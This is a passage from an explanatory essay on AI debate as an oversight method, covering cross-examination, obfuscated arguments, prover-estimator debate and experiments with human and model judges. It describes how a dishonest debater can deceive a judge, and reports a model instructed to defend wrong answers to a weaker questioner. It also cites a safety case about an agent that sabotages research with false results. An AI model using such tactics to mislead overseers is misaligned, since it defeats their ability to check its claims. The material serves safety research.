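2. The honest debater puts a question to a copy of its opponent from the moment just after it made the argument: does "displacement" include the air?
3. The copy answers without knowing which step the honest debater will attack.
4. If the copy says "ice only", the honest debater attacks the step from displacement to overflow. If it says "ice and air", the honest debater attacks the claim that displacement increases.
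5. The honest debater quotes the exchange to the judge, which ties the opponent to that meaning.

The questioning happens outside the main debate, so the judge reads only the exchange that a debater chooses to quote. Developers can easily copy a language model debater by running the model again on the transcript up to that point. Barnes and colleagues had to approximate this with people. In one version, a debater who got an unexpected answer could restart the debate from the earlier point.

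The same method works on a small dispute. Suppose a debater claims that there are five primes up to 10, counting three up to 5 and two "between 5 and 10". There are actually four (2, 3, 5 and 7). If "between" includes 5, the debater has counted 5 twice. If it doesn't, the only prime in the range is 7. In Barnes and colleagues' example, the copy says that the range excludes 5, so the honest debater can challenge the count of two.

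Google DeepMind's *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025) describes a stricter variant. A debater can erase its opponent's memory of the current debate and ask the opponent whether a statement is true or false. The answer then counts in the main debate. A true-or-false question is harder to evade, but it suits disputes about definitions only if the questioner can list the possible meanings.

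### Inconsistent, evasive or merely careless

A dishonest copy may answer the same question differently each time. Barnes and colleagues let the questioner ask it about ten times and choose which answer to show. If copies answer "ice only" 60% of the time and "ice and air" otherwise, asking ten times will produce both answers more than 99% of the time, and the questioner can show the judge the contradiction.

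But repeated questions can also make an honest debater look dishonest. If it misspeaks in 5% of its answers, there is a 40% chance that at least one of ten will be wrong, and a dishonest opponent can show the judge only that one. Barnes and colleagues tell the judge to assume that one debater never lies or misleads, so the honest side could lose the debate over a single slip. Showing the judge how many times the questioner asked, and how often the debater gave each answer, would reduce this risk.

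A commenter on their post argued that a debater could ask a question so obscure and so irrelevant to the dispute that two honest copies would probably answer it differently. Trial lawyers can similarly catch an honest witness in a trivial discrepancy. Cross-examination doesn't settle whether a contradiction matters, so the judge has to decide that by inference.

A copy might also refuse to choose, saying the question is badly framed. Barnes and colleagues suggest rephrasing the question and then showing the judge the refusals. They add that a debater shouldn't be able to rest an argument on a claim if it won't say whether the claim is true. They still think some mixture of evasion and inconsistency might defeat the method.

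### A false story told consistently

Cross-examination can establish what a debater means and reveal contradictions, but it can't by itself show that a consistent account is false. Suppose a debater claims that the captain in a story the judge can't read died before the ship landed. Every copy of the debater may repeat this when questioned, with the same date and cause of death. To expose the lie, the opponent needs evidence from outside the debater's testimony, such as a line from the story in which the captain walks ashore.

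Matching answers from two copies of a model are weaker evidence than matching answers from two people. Police question two suspects separately because the suspects may have failed to agree on some detail beforehand. Copies of a model have the same training and transcript, so they may tell the same lie without agreeing on it first.

The honest debater may be another copy of the same model, which helps it predict what the dishonest one will say. Barnes and colleagues point out that this gives a dishonest debater conflicting incentives, to match its own copies and to surprise an opponent that thinks the same way. They compare this to a game of rock-paper-scissors in which all the players are identical and two teammates must make the same move without consulting each other. They think the game has no equilibrium, so training might be unstable.

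A debater that lies consistently can still be caught. If it always gives the same answers, it has in effect written out its whole argument in advance, including the flaw, and the honest debater can lead the judge to that flaw. More questions make the lie harder to sustain. Twenty answers form 190 pairs, none of which may conflict, and each answer is another claim that the opponent might disprove.

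This reply is convincing for the iceberg, because the volumes have to add up and every consistent account fails somewhere. It is much less convincing for Hall's intentions. "I assumed the auditors would decide" fits almost any email Hall might have sent, and further questions may only produce more detail. A language model may also need less effort than a person to keep a false story consistent. The reply also depends on the honest debater finding the flaw, which it can't always do when an argument is very long.

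The reply has theoretical support where the judge can make a final check. Barnes and colleagues report that cross-examination extends the questions debate can settle, in principle, from a class called PSPACE to a larger one, NEXP. PSPACE covers problems a computer can solve with a moderate amount of memory, however long it takes. NEXP includes problems whose solutions may be far too long for anyone to read. The judge can rely on such a solution because separate copies of the debater must give matching answers about any small part of it.

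Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras use the same idea in *Scalable AI Safety via Doubly-Efficient Debate* (2023). The judge has to check only one disputed step, as in the debates about long calculations, but most real disputes don't have such a step.

Barnes and colleagues found the method promising in several debates, but they gave no accuracy figures. It also depends on good questions, which are hard to produce automatically. *Cross-Examiner* (2025) tested tools that write follow-up questions to check whether a model's explanation is consistent. The best tools combined a language model with rule-based methods, and more than 55% of their usable questions got the top score from at least two human raters. For the best tool that used only a language model, the share was less than half. The average quality of the questions fell when the tools produced more of them.

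### When an answer counts as evidence

*Human-LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* holds that when a person questions a single model, an answer counts as evidence for a claim only if a false claim would have a known chance of failing the check no matter what the model says. Questions that only ask for clarification may help the person decide what to check next, but the answers don't count as evidence.

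In the paper's example, a model claims that a conference schedule has no conflicts. The organiser lists every requirement the schedule must meet, draws one at random, and asks the model to point to the relevant entries. The organiser compares those entries with the original records. If Lee's keynote runs from 10:00 to 10:30 and Lee's panel starts at 10:15, the schedule fails the check, however persuasive the model is.

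A single passed check may prove very little. Suppose a schedule fails only one of 100 requirements, and the organiser does each check correctly 90% of the time. A random check then has only a 0.9% chance of exposing the failure. To keep the chance of accepting a bad schedule below 5%, the organiser would need 332 passes in a row. Each extra check would also give the organiser another chance to reject a good schedule by mistake.

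When the organiser follows up suspicious answers, the model's answers can steer the checks towards parts of the schedule that contain no errors. The paper suggests reserving a fixed share of the checks for random draws. If half the checks are random, the organiser needs about twice as many passes for the same guarantee, although the follow-up questions may expose a conflict sooner.

Few questions in a trial or an AI debate meet this standard, because nobody knows how often a false account would survive them. The question about the iceberg comes closer. Each meaning makes one step of the argument false, so the judge will see a flaw whichever meaning the copy chooses, if the judge can follow the physics.

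### Questions from the judge

A judge can also ask questions. Khan and colleagues compared debates in which human judges could comment or ask questions after each round with debates that judges read as finished transcripts. The judges were equally accurate in both. This surprised the researchers, who had expected questions to direct the debate towards whatever the judge was unsure about.

The test gave judges only two chances to intervene, so it could have missed a small benefit. But any benefit is probably small, because an opponent who has read the story is more likely than the judge to know what to ask. Also, the debaters' failure to address a judge's concern contributed to only 5% of the wrong verdicts in debates, far fewer than the honest side's poor use of evidence did.

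Model judges did somewhat worse when a model questioned the debaters, but in consultancies, more rounds of questioning made them more accurate. Khan and colleagues suggest that asking questions made the judges in consultancies less inclined to defer to the consultant, but the extra rounds also gave them more to read.

In other experiments, by Michael and colleagues and by Rahman and colleagues, human judges could question the debaters. Neither study tested what the questions contributed, so the benefits of debate in these studies may have had nothing to do with the questioning.

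Carro, Mester and colleagues (2026), in *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*, tested people on little-known scientific and technological developments. Accuracy rose from 41.3% to 57.6% after a debate, but went from 51.25% to 48.75% after a consultancy that included questions. The participants apparently read finished sessions in which someone else had asked the questions, and they might have done better asking their own.

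The experiments in *Human-LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* show that the result of questioning depends heavily on whether the judge can assess the answers. Claude Haiku 4.5 questioned the stronger Claude Sonnet 4.6, which was told to defend a wrong answer, on 198 graduate-level science questions. Haiku accepted the wrong answer 12 times (6.1%). When Sonnet was also told that its questioner was a smaller model, Haiku accepted the wrong answer 18 times (9.1%), but the difference could be due to chance.

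On a harder test, Humanity's Last Exam, Sonnet was not told to deceive. Haiku accepted 32% of Sonnet's wrong initial answers unchanged and only 25% of its right ones. A stronger pair did better: Gemini 3.1 Pro accepted 37% of GPT-5.5's wrong answers and 74% of its right ones. The paper suggests that Haiku may have lacked the knowledge to check difficult claims and so challenged only the parts it partly understood. These tests didn't use the paper's random checks or include a comparison with a judge that asked no questions.

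None of these judges could question an earlier copy, so the models always knew what had already been said against them when they answered.

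## Debate designs that rest on argument alone

In many designs for AI debate, the judge sees only the debaters' arguments and their answers to questions, with no exhibits, matched quotations or test results. The judge can still have a basis for deciding without trusting either debater if they narrow their dispute to a point the judge can settle by thinking about it. The original theory of AI debate relies on this, so it depends on the judge's own competence.

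### Narrowing a dispute to one small claim

Imagine a game with ten stones on a table. Two players take turns removing one or two stones, and whoever takes the last stone wins. Alice claims that the player who moves first can always win. A judge who knows the rules but no strategy can't tell whether this is true, so Alice and Bob settle it by playing:

1. Alice takes one stone, leaving nine.
2. Bob takes two and Alice takes one, leaving six.
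3. Bob takes one and Alice takes two, leaving three.
4. Bob takes two and Alice takes the last stone.

The judge only has to check that every move was legal and see who took the last stone. The game could have gone many other ways, but Bob chose these replies to try to win, so Bob's defeat is evidence about the games they didn't play. Irving and colleagues make the same point about the board game Go, where a beginner who can't follow either player's strategy can still count the score at the end. This evidence is weaker if Bob plays badly. If the game started with nine stones, Alice's claim would be false, but Alice could still beat a careless Bob.

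In a spoken or written debate, claims take the place of moves. Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues (2025), in *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate*, give an example in which one model writes a large change to a program and another reviews it:

1. The reviewer says that one function returns the wrong value for a certain input.
2. The coder traces the function step by step and says the value is right.
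3. The reviewer picks one step, which calls a function from a shared library, and says the library doesn't behave that way.
4. The coder cites the library's documentation.
5. The reviewer says that the live system runs a different version of the library from the one in the documentation.

The judge can now decide the dispute without understanding the program, by checking which version is installed. If the judge can't check, the coder and the reviewer will contradict each other about the version number. Unlike Alice and Bob's game, which ended with something the judge could see, this debate ended with a fact about a computer somewhere else. Narrowing a dispute leaves a smaller claim to settle, but if that claim is about the outside world, settling it still takes outside evidence.

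### What the PSPACE result means

Irving and colleagues worked out how much narrowing could achieve in theory. They replaced the human judge with a polynomial-time algorithm, whose work grows no faster than some fixed power of the question's length. Doubling the length might quadruple the work. For much harder problems, each extra letter may double the work, so the judge can't answer even fairly short questions alone.

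Each turn of debate adds to what this limited judge can decide:

| What the judge hears | What the judge can decide |
|---|---|
| Nothing | Questions it can work out alone |
| One proposed answer | Questions whose answer is easy to check once someone has found it, such as a completed sudoku |
| An answer and an objection | Whether some answer survives every possible objection |
| A number of turns that can grow with the question's length | Any problem in PSPACE |

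PSPACE is the class of problems a computer can solve with limited memory but unlimited time, and it includes perfect play in Go with a limit on the number of turns. By the theorem, every problem in this class has a polynomial-time judge for which perfect play by the debaters leads to the right answer.

The result assumes perfect play, which may require unlimited computing power that no real debater has, and a judge who decides the final claim correctly. It also concerns problems in PSPACE, which contain everything needed to solve them, as the rules of Go do. Whether Hall, the finance director, meant to deceive the bank can't be worked out from the question alone. Irving and colleagues call the result only an analogy.

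### One step of an argument that someone could write out

*Scalable AI Safety via Doubly-Efficient Debate* drops the assumption that the honest debater has unlimited computing power. In its protocols, the honest debater needs little more computation than solving the problem would take, and can still win against an opponent with unlimited computing power. In the simpler versions, the number of human judgements stays the same however long the argument is.

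The judge in this theory consults an "oracle", a source whose answers count as correct. The oracle stands for human judgement and any outside feedback, such as search results or sensor readings. The mathematics is the same either way, but a sensor reading gives the judge something to check that doesn't depend on the debaters. If the oracle is only a person's opinion, the debate rests on argument.

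*Scalable AI Safety via Doubly-Efficient Debate* illustrates the protocol with a review of research on whether caffeine helps students learn. Debater A searches for studies, drops any with clearly flawed methods, and combines the rest. For one study, A estimates a 75% chance that a person would call it clearly flawed. Debater B disputes the estimate, so human raters judge the study. A wins if close to 75% of them call it clearly flawed. Otherwise, B wins.

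The raters' answers show what people think of the study, but people may be wrong about whether it is flawed. If most raters overlook the same flaw, as jurors and lawyers tended to in Kovera's research, A can win by predicting their mistake. One open problem the paper lists is what happens when the oracle answers some questions wrongly.

The paper opens with the example of a long legal contract, of which human raters would have to read only a small, fixed number of sentences. The pole dispute between Rogers and Aliant shows how this could fail, because even a close reading of the English sentence would not have revealed the French text that changed the regulator's mind.

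The protocol also requires an argument that a patient person could check in full, even though nobody will. *Debate, Oracles, and Obfuscated Arguments* explains why this is a serious restriction. A model's own reasoning may be short even when the version a person could follow is too long for the model to write out. The debaters then have to break the problem into parts and explore only some of them, as Alice and Bob explored only one game.

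### The physics debates

Barnes and colleagues tried this kind of exploration in their 2019 physics debates at OpenAI, using puzzles from the book *Thinking Physics*. They had also tried questions about texts hidden from the judge, but preferred physics partly because it uses concepts the judge finds unfamiliar and confusing.

Barnes and colleagues rejected a question about how a slinky, a loose coiled spring, behaves. Videos clearly show what happens, but neither the debaters nor the researchers could easily find a convincing explanation. The team did not expect debate to work where a debater could only say that it had seen the evidence.

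In the structured debates, each side supported its answer with two to four short claims and objected to the other side's claims. The next round covered a single objection, and the verdict depended on who won the last and narrowest round. To make the test harder, the team let the dishonest debater choose which objection to pursue.

Dishonest debaters often broke a problem down in the wrong way and then made claims that were each true, so the honest debater couldn't win by attacking any one of them. The team therefore let debaters dispute whether the claims, taken together, supported the answer. Questioning earlier copies of a debater dealt with shifting definitions, but one problem remained that none of these rules could fix.

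### An error that nobody can find

Barnes and Christiano, in *Debate update*, reported in 2020 that a dishonest debater could often build a long argument that contained a fatal error, but in which the error was very hard to locate. They called this an obfuscated argument. A debater with a wrong answer to defend can build one as follows:

1. Choose a related claim that would probably be true if the answer were right, and has about an even chance of being true if the answer is wrong.
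2. Make sure the claim is substantial enough to support the answer, and sounds like something an honest debater would say.
3. Assert it, and argue that the answer follows.
4. Defend the claim in the same way, with further claims.

The debater doesn't know which of these claims are false, and an honest opponent with the same knowledge can't tell either, though both know the conclusion is wrong. Barnes and Christiano believed they could construct such arguments for every physics question they had been studying. The only obvious way to find the error was to examine every claim, because at the early steps it was unclear which half of the argument contained it.

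A debater can know that an argument contains an error and still be unable to find it. For example, RSA-2048 is a 617-digit number made by multiplying two secret primes. A quick test proves that it isn't prime without revealing its factors. Suppose a dishonest debater says that it is prime, divides the candidates for the smaller factor into 1,000 ranges, and claims that each range contains no factor. Exactly one of these claims is false. To identify it, the honest debater would have to do much of the work of finding the factor, which is so hard that people use such numbers to protect secrets.

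The honest debater can only guess which range contains the factor. If all the ranges are equally likely to contain it, 999 times out of 1,000 the honest debater will challenge a true claim that a range has no factor. The debaters can then narrow that range down to a single number, and the judge will divide RSA-2048 by it and find that it isn't a factor. The liar wins even though the judge has made no mistake.

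The judge can't solve this by believing an opponent who is sure there is an error somewhere, because a dishonest debater can say the same about a sound argument. In both cases the judge sees a long argument that one debater trusts and the other doesn't. Every step the judge examines in the sound argument is correct, and so is almost every step in the obfuscated one.

Barnes and Christiano don't think the RSA example would cause trouble in practice, since an honest debater could explain that factors are hard to find and that failing to find one proves little. The physics arguments were harder to tell apart. Two honest arguments that they mapped already contained about 30 claims with less than half of each argument written out. At the ends of the branches, the two sides' probabilities differed by at most four percentage points. The judge often had to be at least 99% confident about a claim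 to side with the honest debater.

Debaters in the physics debates may have been able to quote Wikipedia, as a note on one of the mapped arguments suggests by mentioning which quotations would be available. If so, the judges did not depend entirely on the debaters' own words. But a quotation about buoyancy would support only one claim, and the debaters would still not know which claim needed support.

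Barnes and Christiano concluded that judges can trust an argument only if it is short enough that a random search would find a single error, or robust enough to survive a few errors. They also suspected that many important decisions can't be justified by either kind of argument. Experts often know things from long experience, and may be right to feel 90% sure without being able to write an argument that a layperson could verify.

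### Betting on where the error is

Brown-Cohen and colleagues responded with a protocol called prover-estimator debate, in which the opponent no longer has to find the error:

1. Alice, the prover, gives an answer and breaks the case for it into a few smaller claims.
2. Bob, the estimator, gives probabilities for those claims.
3. Alice chooses one claim to break down further, and says whether Bob's probability for it is too high, too low or about right.
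4. They repeat this until they reach a claim that a person can judge.
5. The person decides whether that claim is true, and the protocol compares the verdict with Bob's last estimate.

Alice gains if Bob's estimate was wrong in the direction she named, and loses if it was wrong in the other direction. She can also gain in earlier rounds by catching estimates that are inconsistent with each other.

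Suppose Alice makes ten claims, one of them false, and neither side can tell which. Bob gives each claim a 90% chance of being true. If Alice picks one at random and says that Bob's estimate is too low, she has a 90% chance of gaining 0.1 and a 10% chance of losing 0.9, so on average she gains nothing. In the older kind of debate, Alice would have won most of the time because Bob couldn't name the false claim.

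However, Bob can also use doubt to defeat some sound arguments. Brown-Cohen and colleagues therefore assume that an honest Alice can find a stable argument, one whose conclusion doesn't depend on small changes in the probabilities of its parts. Suppose 200 of 300 studies find that a drug works. Fifty of the 200 would have to be wrong to produce even a tie. If the faulty studies were equally likely to be any of the 200, each would need a 25% chance of being wrong. A ten-step proof is much more fragile because one wrong step ruins it. If that step were equally likely to be any of the ten, each would need only a 10% chance of being wrong.

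The stability measure ρ compares the chance that the conclusion changes with the chance that any one part is wrong. It is 4 for the drug studies and 10 for the proof. It also affects how much training the debaters need. For an argument with five levels of claims, developers would need on the order of ρ⁵ debates to get a useful signal, which is roughly 1,000 when ρ is 4 and 100,000 when it is 10.

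An honest Alice who has only an unstable argument will tend to lose. The protocol therefore errs towards rejecting true answers, which makes it less useful, but it shouldn't reward false ones. Brown-Cohen and colleagues suggest that debaters could prove mathematical claims in Lean and use the protocol for less precise claims. Lean is a language in which software can check every step of a proof, so the mathematical claims would no longer depend on a judge's opinion.

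An earlier version of the paper defined stability wrongly, which led to an error in the main theorem. Lijie Chen, Jiawei Li and Zhiyang Xun, who later joined as authors, found and corrected the error, and the July 2026 revision contains the new proof. The proof shows that a good enough Bob exists and needs only moderately more computation than Alice. But the procedure it uses to construct this Bob requires the true answers, so developers can't run it and would have to hope that training finds such a Bob.

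The human verdict at the end counts as the truth, whether or not training succeeds. *How to Avoid Debate* (2026) also treats the human verdict this way. It proposes protocols with a single prover and no opponent, but its judge still relies on an oracle.

### Tasks with and without a hidden text

In 2024, Kenton and colleagues found little or no benefit from debate on tasks without a hidden article, where the judge could read the whole question and had no quotations to verify. According to Carro and colleagues, debate on those tasks could make judges less accurate than they were when answering directly, if the judge was much weaker than the debaters or was the same model as the debaters.

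One explanation is that a judge needs to be weak enough to learn something from the debaters but strong enough to follow them. Kenton and colleagues also suggested that judging a debate may be unfamiliar to models trained to answer questions directly. The models they tested are now far out of date, so the sizes of the effects are weak evidence about current systems.

### Judges with only their memory to check against

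In October 2026, Carro and colleagues tested debate without a hidden text on both people and models. Claude Opus 4.5 argued both sides of questions about ten scientific and technological developments, with three turns of up to 100 words per side. The researchers told human judges not to consult the internet, chatbots, books or any other source, so the judges could only compare the debaters' claims with each other and with what they already knew.

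That may have been enough for some questions. In one debate, the true statement was that the United States banned supersonic passenger flights in the 1970s, and the false one was that it had only paid for exploratory research and then given up. One debater pointed out that the Concorde airliner began commercial service in 1976, while the other said that nobody had developed a reliable supersonic aircraft. Only a judge who already knows about Concorde can decide between these claims.

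The table shows accuracy before and after a debate, for people and for models that received no instructions about what to believe.

| Judge | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| People | 41.3% | 57.6% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 92.9% | 96.0% (not significant) |
| GPT-5.2 | 84.8% | 90.4% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 91.8% | 91.3% (not significant) |
| GPT-4o | 86.4% | 84.8% (not significant) |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 85.3% | 78.9% (not significant) |
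| Gemma 3 4B | 72.3% | 47.5% |

Among the 92 people, 21% switched from the wrong statement to the right one and 4% switched the other way. Those who started with a mistaken view of the general topic improved most, from 20% to 44% correct. People who heard a single consultant became much more confident without becoming more accurate. After the session, the debate group was 9 percentage points more accurate than the consultancy group, a gap that could easily be due to chance with groups of this size.

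The theory of cheap talk predicts that people who cannot check anything should learn nothing from two opposed debaters. The people in this study may have improved partly because they did know something relevant. The rules may also have made the lies easier to spot. Carro and colleagues required the debater with the false statement to build its whole case on a broader falsehood, such as the claim that nobody had developed reliable supersonic aircraft. A debater free to choose its own lies might have picked one that fitted better with what people remember.

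Most of the models, by contrast, already knew the answers, so debate had little to add and could lead them to abandon a correct view. In other tests, the researchers gave model judges a true or false belief about the topic and told them to consider only that belief and the arguments, not their general knowledge. This removed the only thing the models could have checked the arguments against. When given a false belief, Claude Sonnet 4 was right 13% of the time before the debate and 8% after it. But Gemini 2.5 Pro improved from 4% to 20% under the same instructions, so the result also depends on the model.

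### Values and forecasts

Exhibits cannot settle every question. Suppose a city has to choose between repairing a bridge and opening a clinic. Engineers can inspect the bridge and officials can count the patients, but no document shows how much a shorter commute matters compared with earlier treatment.

Carro and colleagues left out questions of this kind because they could not have measured accuracy on them. A debate might change people's minds about the clinic without improving their judgement. In one respect, though, the theory of debate suits values better than facts. If the question is what the city's residents would favour after careful thought, their judgement is the right oracle, and no hidden document could prove it wrong. But it is hard to tell whether a debate has helped them think or only appealed to their sympathies, since the verdict looks the same in both cases.

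Forecasts, unlike values, can eventually be checked against evidence. If two debaters disagree about whether the bridge will need to close within five years, the city can wait and see. Developers can then reward the debaters for accuracy, but rewarding whichever debater is closer to the outcome will train debaters to be overconfident. Barnes and Christiano consider a claim that has a 98% chance of being true. A debater that says 99.99% will be closer to the outcome 98% of the time than one that correctly says 98%.

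One proposal is to score debaters with a rule that punishes confident mistakes. Under a logarithmic rule, the overconfident debater gains about 0.02 points on its honest opponent when the claim is true and loses about 5.3 when it is false, for an average loss of about 0.09. The rule can be applied only once somebody knows the outcome. A council that has to decide this year can check the debaters' facts about the bridge and their past forecasts, but not their current forecast.

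### When thinking is enough

The best case for relying on argument comes from mathematics. A proof needs no outside facts, and a patient judge can check each step by applying rules. When debaters disagreed about the number of primes below 16, the judge only had to notice that 15 is 3 times 5. Barnes and colleagues were confident enough about formal mathematics to study less precise reasoning instead.

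However, RSA-2048 is also a mathematical example, and there the honest debater couldn't say which number to test, even though the judge could test any number the debaters chose. Checkable steps are therefore not enough unless someone can find the faulty one. If the whole proof is short enough to check, the debaters can write it out for a program to check. Lean has checked a proof of one of the main theorems about doubly-efficient debate in this way. Debate is most useful when an argument is too long to check in full but an opponent can still find the error.

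Disputes about outside facts are different, because a judge can't work out by reasoning alone which library version a company runs or whether Hall spoke to the auditors. Argument can expose a story that contradicts itself or something the judge knows, but not a false story that fits everything the judge has heard. Most practical questions combine both kinds of dispute. In the caffeine review, the judge might check the statistics by reasoning, but would have to see the studies to know what the researchers measured.

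### What a safety case would ask of the judge

*An alignment safety case sketch based on debate* (Buhl, Pfau and colleagues, 2025) considers what a developer would have to show before relying on debate. A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe for a particular use. This one concerns an AI agent that does research inside an AI company and might sabotage the work by reporting false results. The developer trains the agent through debate to give correct answers, and keeps training it while it is in use.

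A model that imitates human judges would give the verdicts. The developer would have to show that the human judges make only limited systematic errors and that the model imitates them closely enough. Random mistakes matter less because they tend to cancel out over many debates. But if judges consistently misread one type of statistical claim, debaters could learn in training to steer every dispute towards claims of that type.

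Buhl and colleagues suggest trial debates in subjects such as mathematics, where researchers can check human verdicts against known answers. But judges who do well in these trials may do worse on questions without known answers, and nobody knows how low the error rate must be. Buhl and colleagues expect good human input to be one of the hardest requirements to meet. They exclude value judgements, and propose giving judges better tools or letting debaters block types of claims that people tend to misjudge.

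A judge who decides every small claim correctly could still approve a false conclusion if a debater shifts the meaning of a word between claims, as in the iceberg debate. Prover-estimator debate has no cross-examination to catch this. The judge might also reject good advice, because experienced researchers often can't explain step by step why one project looks more promising than another.

The sketch allows for some wrong verdicts by keeping the agent in an isolated data centre that the developer regularly resets, so that a few errors can't cause a disaster. Even so, Buhl and colleagues did not think anyone could yet make a strong safety argument this way.

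### What each design lets the judge check

The table compares these designs with the ones that give the judge quotations, pixels, code or links.

| Design | What the judge can check | Who checks it | What stays unchecked |
|---|---|---|---|
| Free-form debate, Irving and colleagues | Whether the last claim fits what the judge knows | The judge | Facts the judge doesn't know |
| Pixel debate, Irving and colleagues | The brightness of each revealed pixel | The game's software | The rest of the image |
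| Hidden story, Khan and colleagues | Whether the quoted words occur in the story | Software | The surrounding story, and whether the quotation supports the answer |
| Code and puzzles, Elasky and colleagues | What a program or rule does | The judge, by hand | Any step the judge skips or traces wrongly |
| Claims about COVID-19, Rahman and colleagues | Whether the arguments fit what the judge knows | The judge | Whether the linked sources support the debaters |
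| Physics puzzles, Barnes and colleagues | The last, narrowest claim | The judge | Errors in steps that the debaters didn't pursue |
| Doubly-efficient debate | One disputed step | Human raters, or an outside source such as a sensor | Whether the raters or the source are right |
| Prover-estimator debate, Brown-Cohen and colleagues | One small claim, to compare with Bob's estimate | A human judge | Whether the human judge is right |
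| Tasks without a hidden article, Kenton and colleagues | The question, and whether the reasoning holds up | The judge | Anything the judge can't work out |
| Science and technology questions, Carro and colleagues | Whether the arguments fit what the judge remembers | The judge | Every fact the judge didn't already know |
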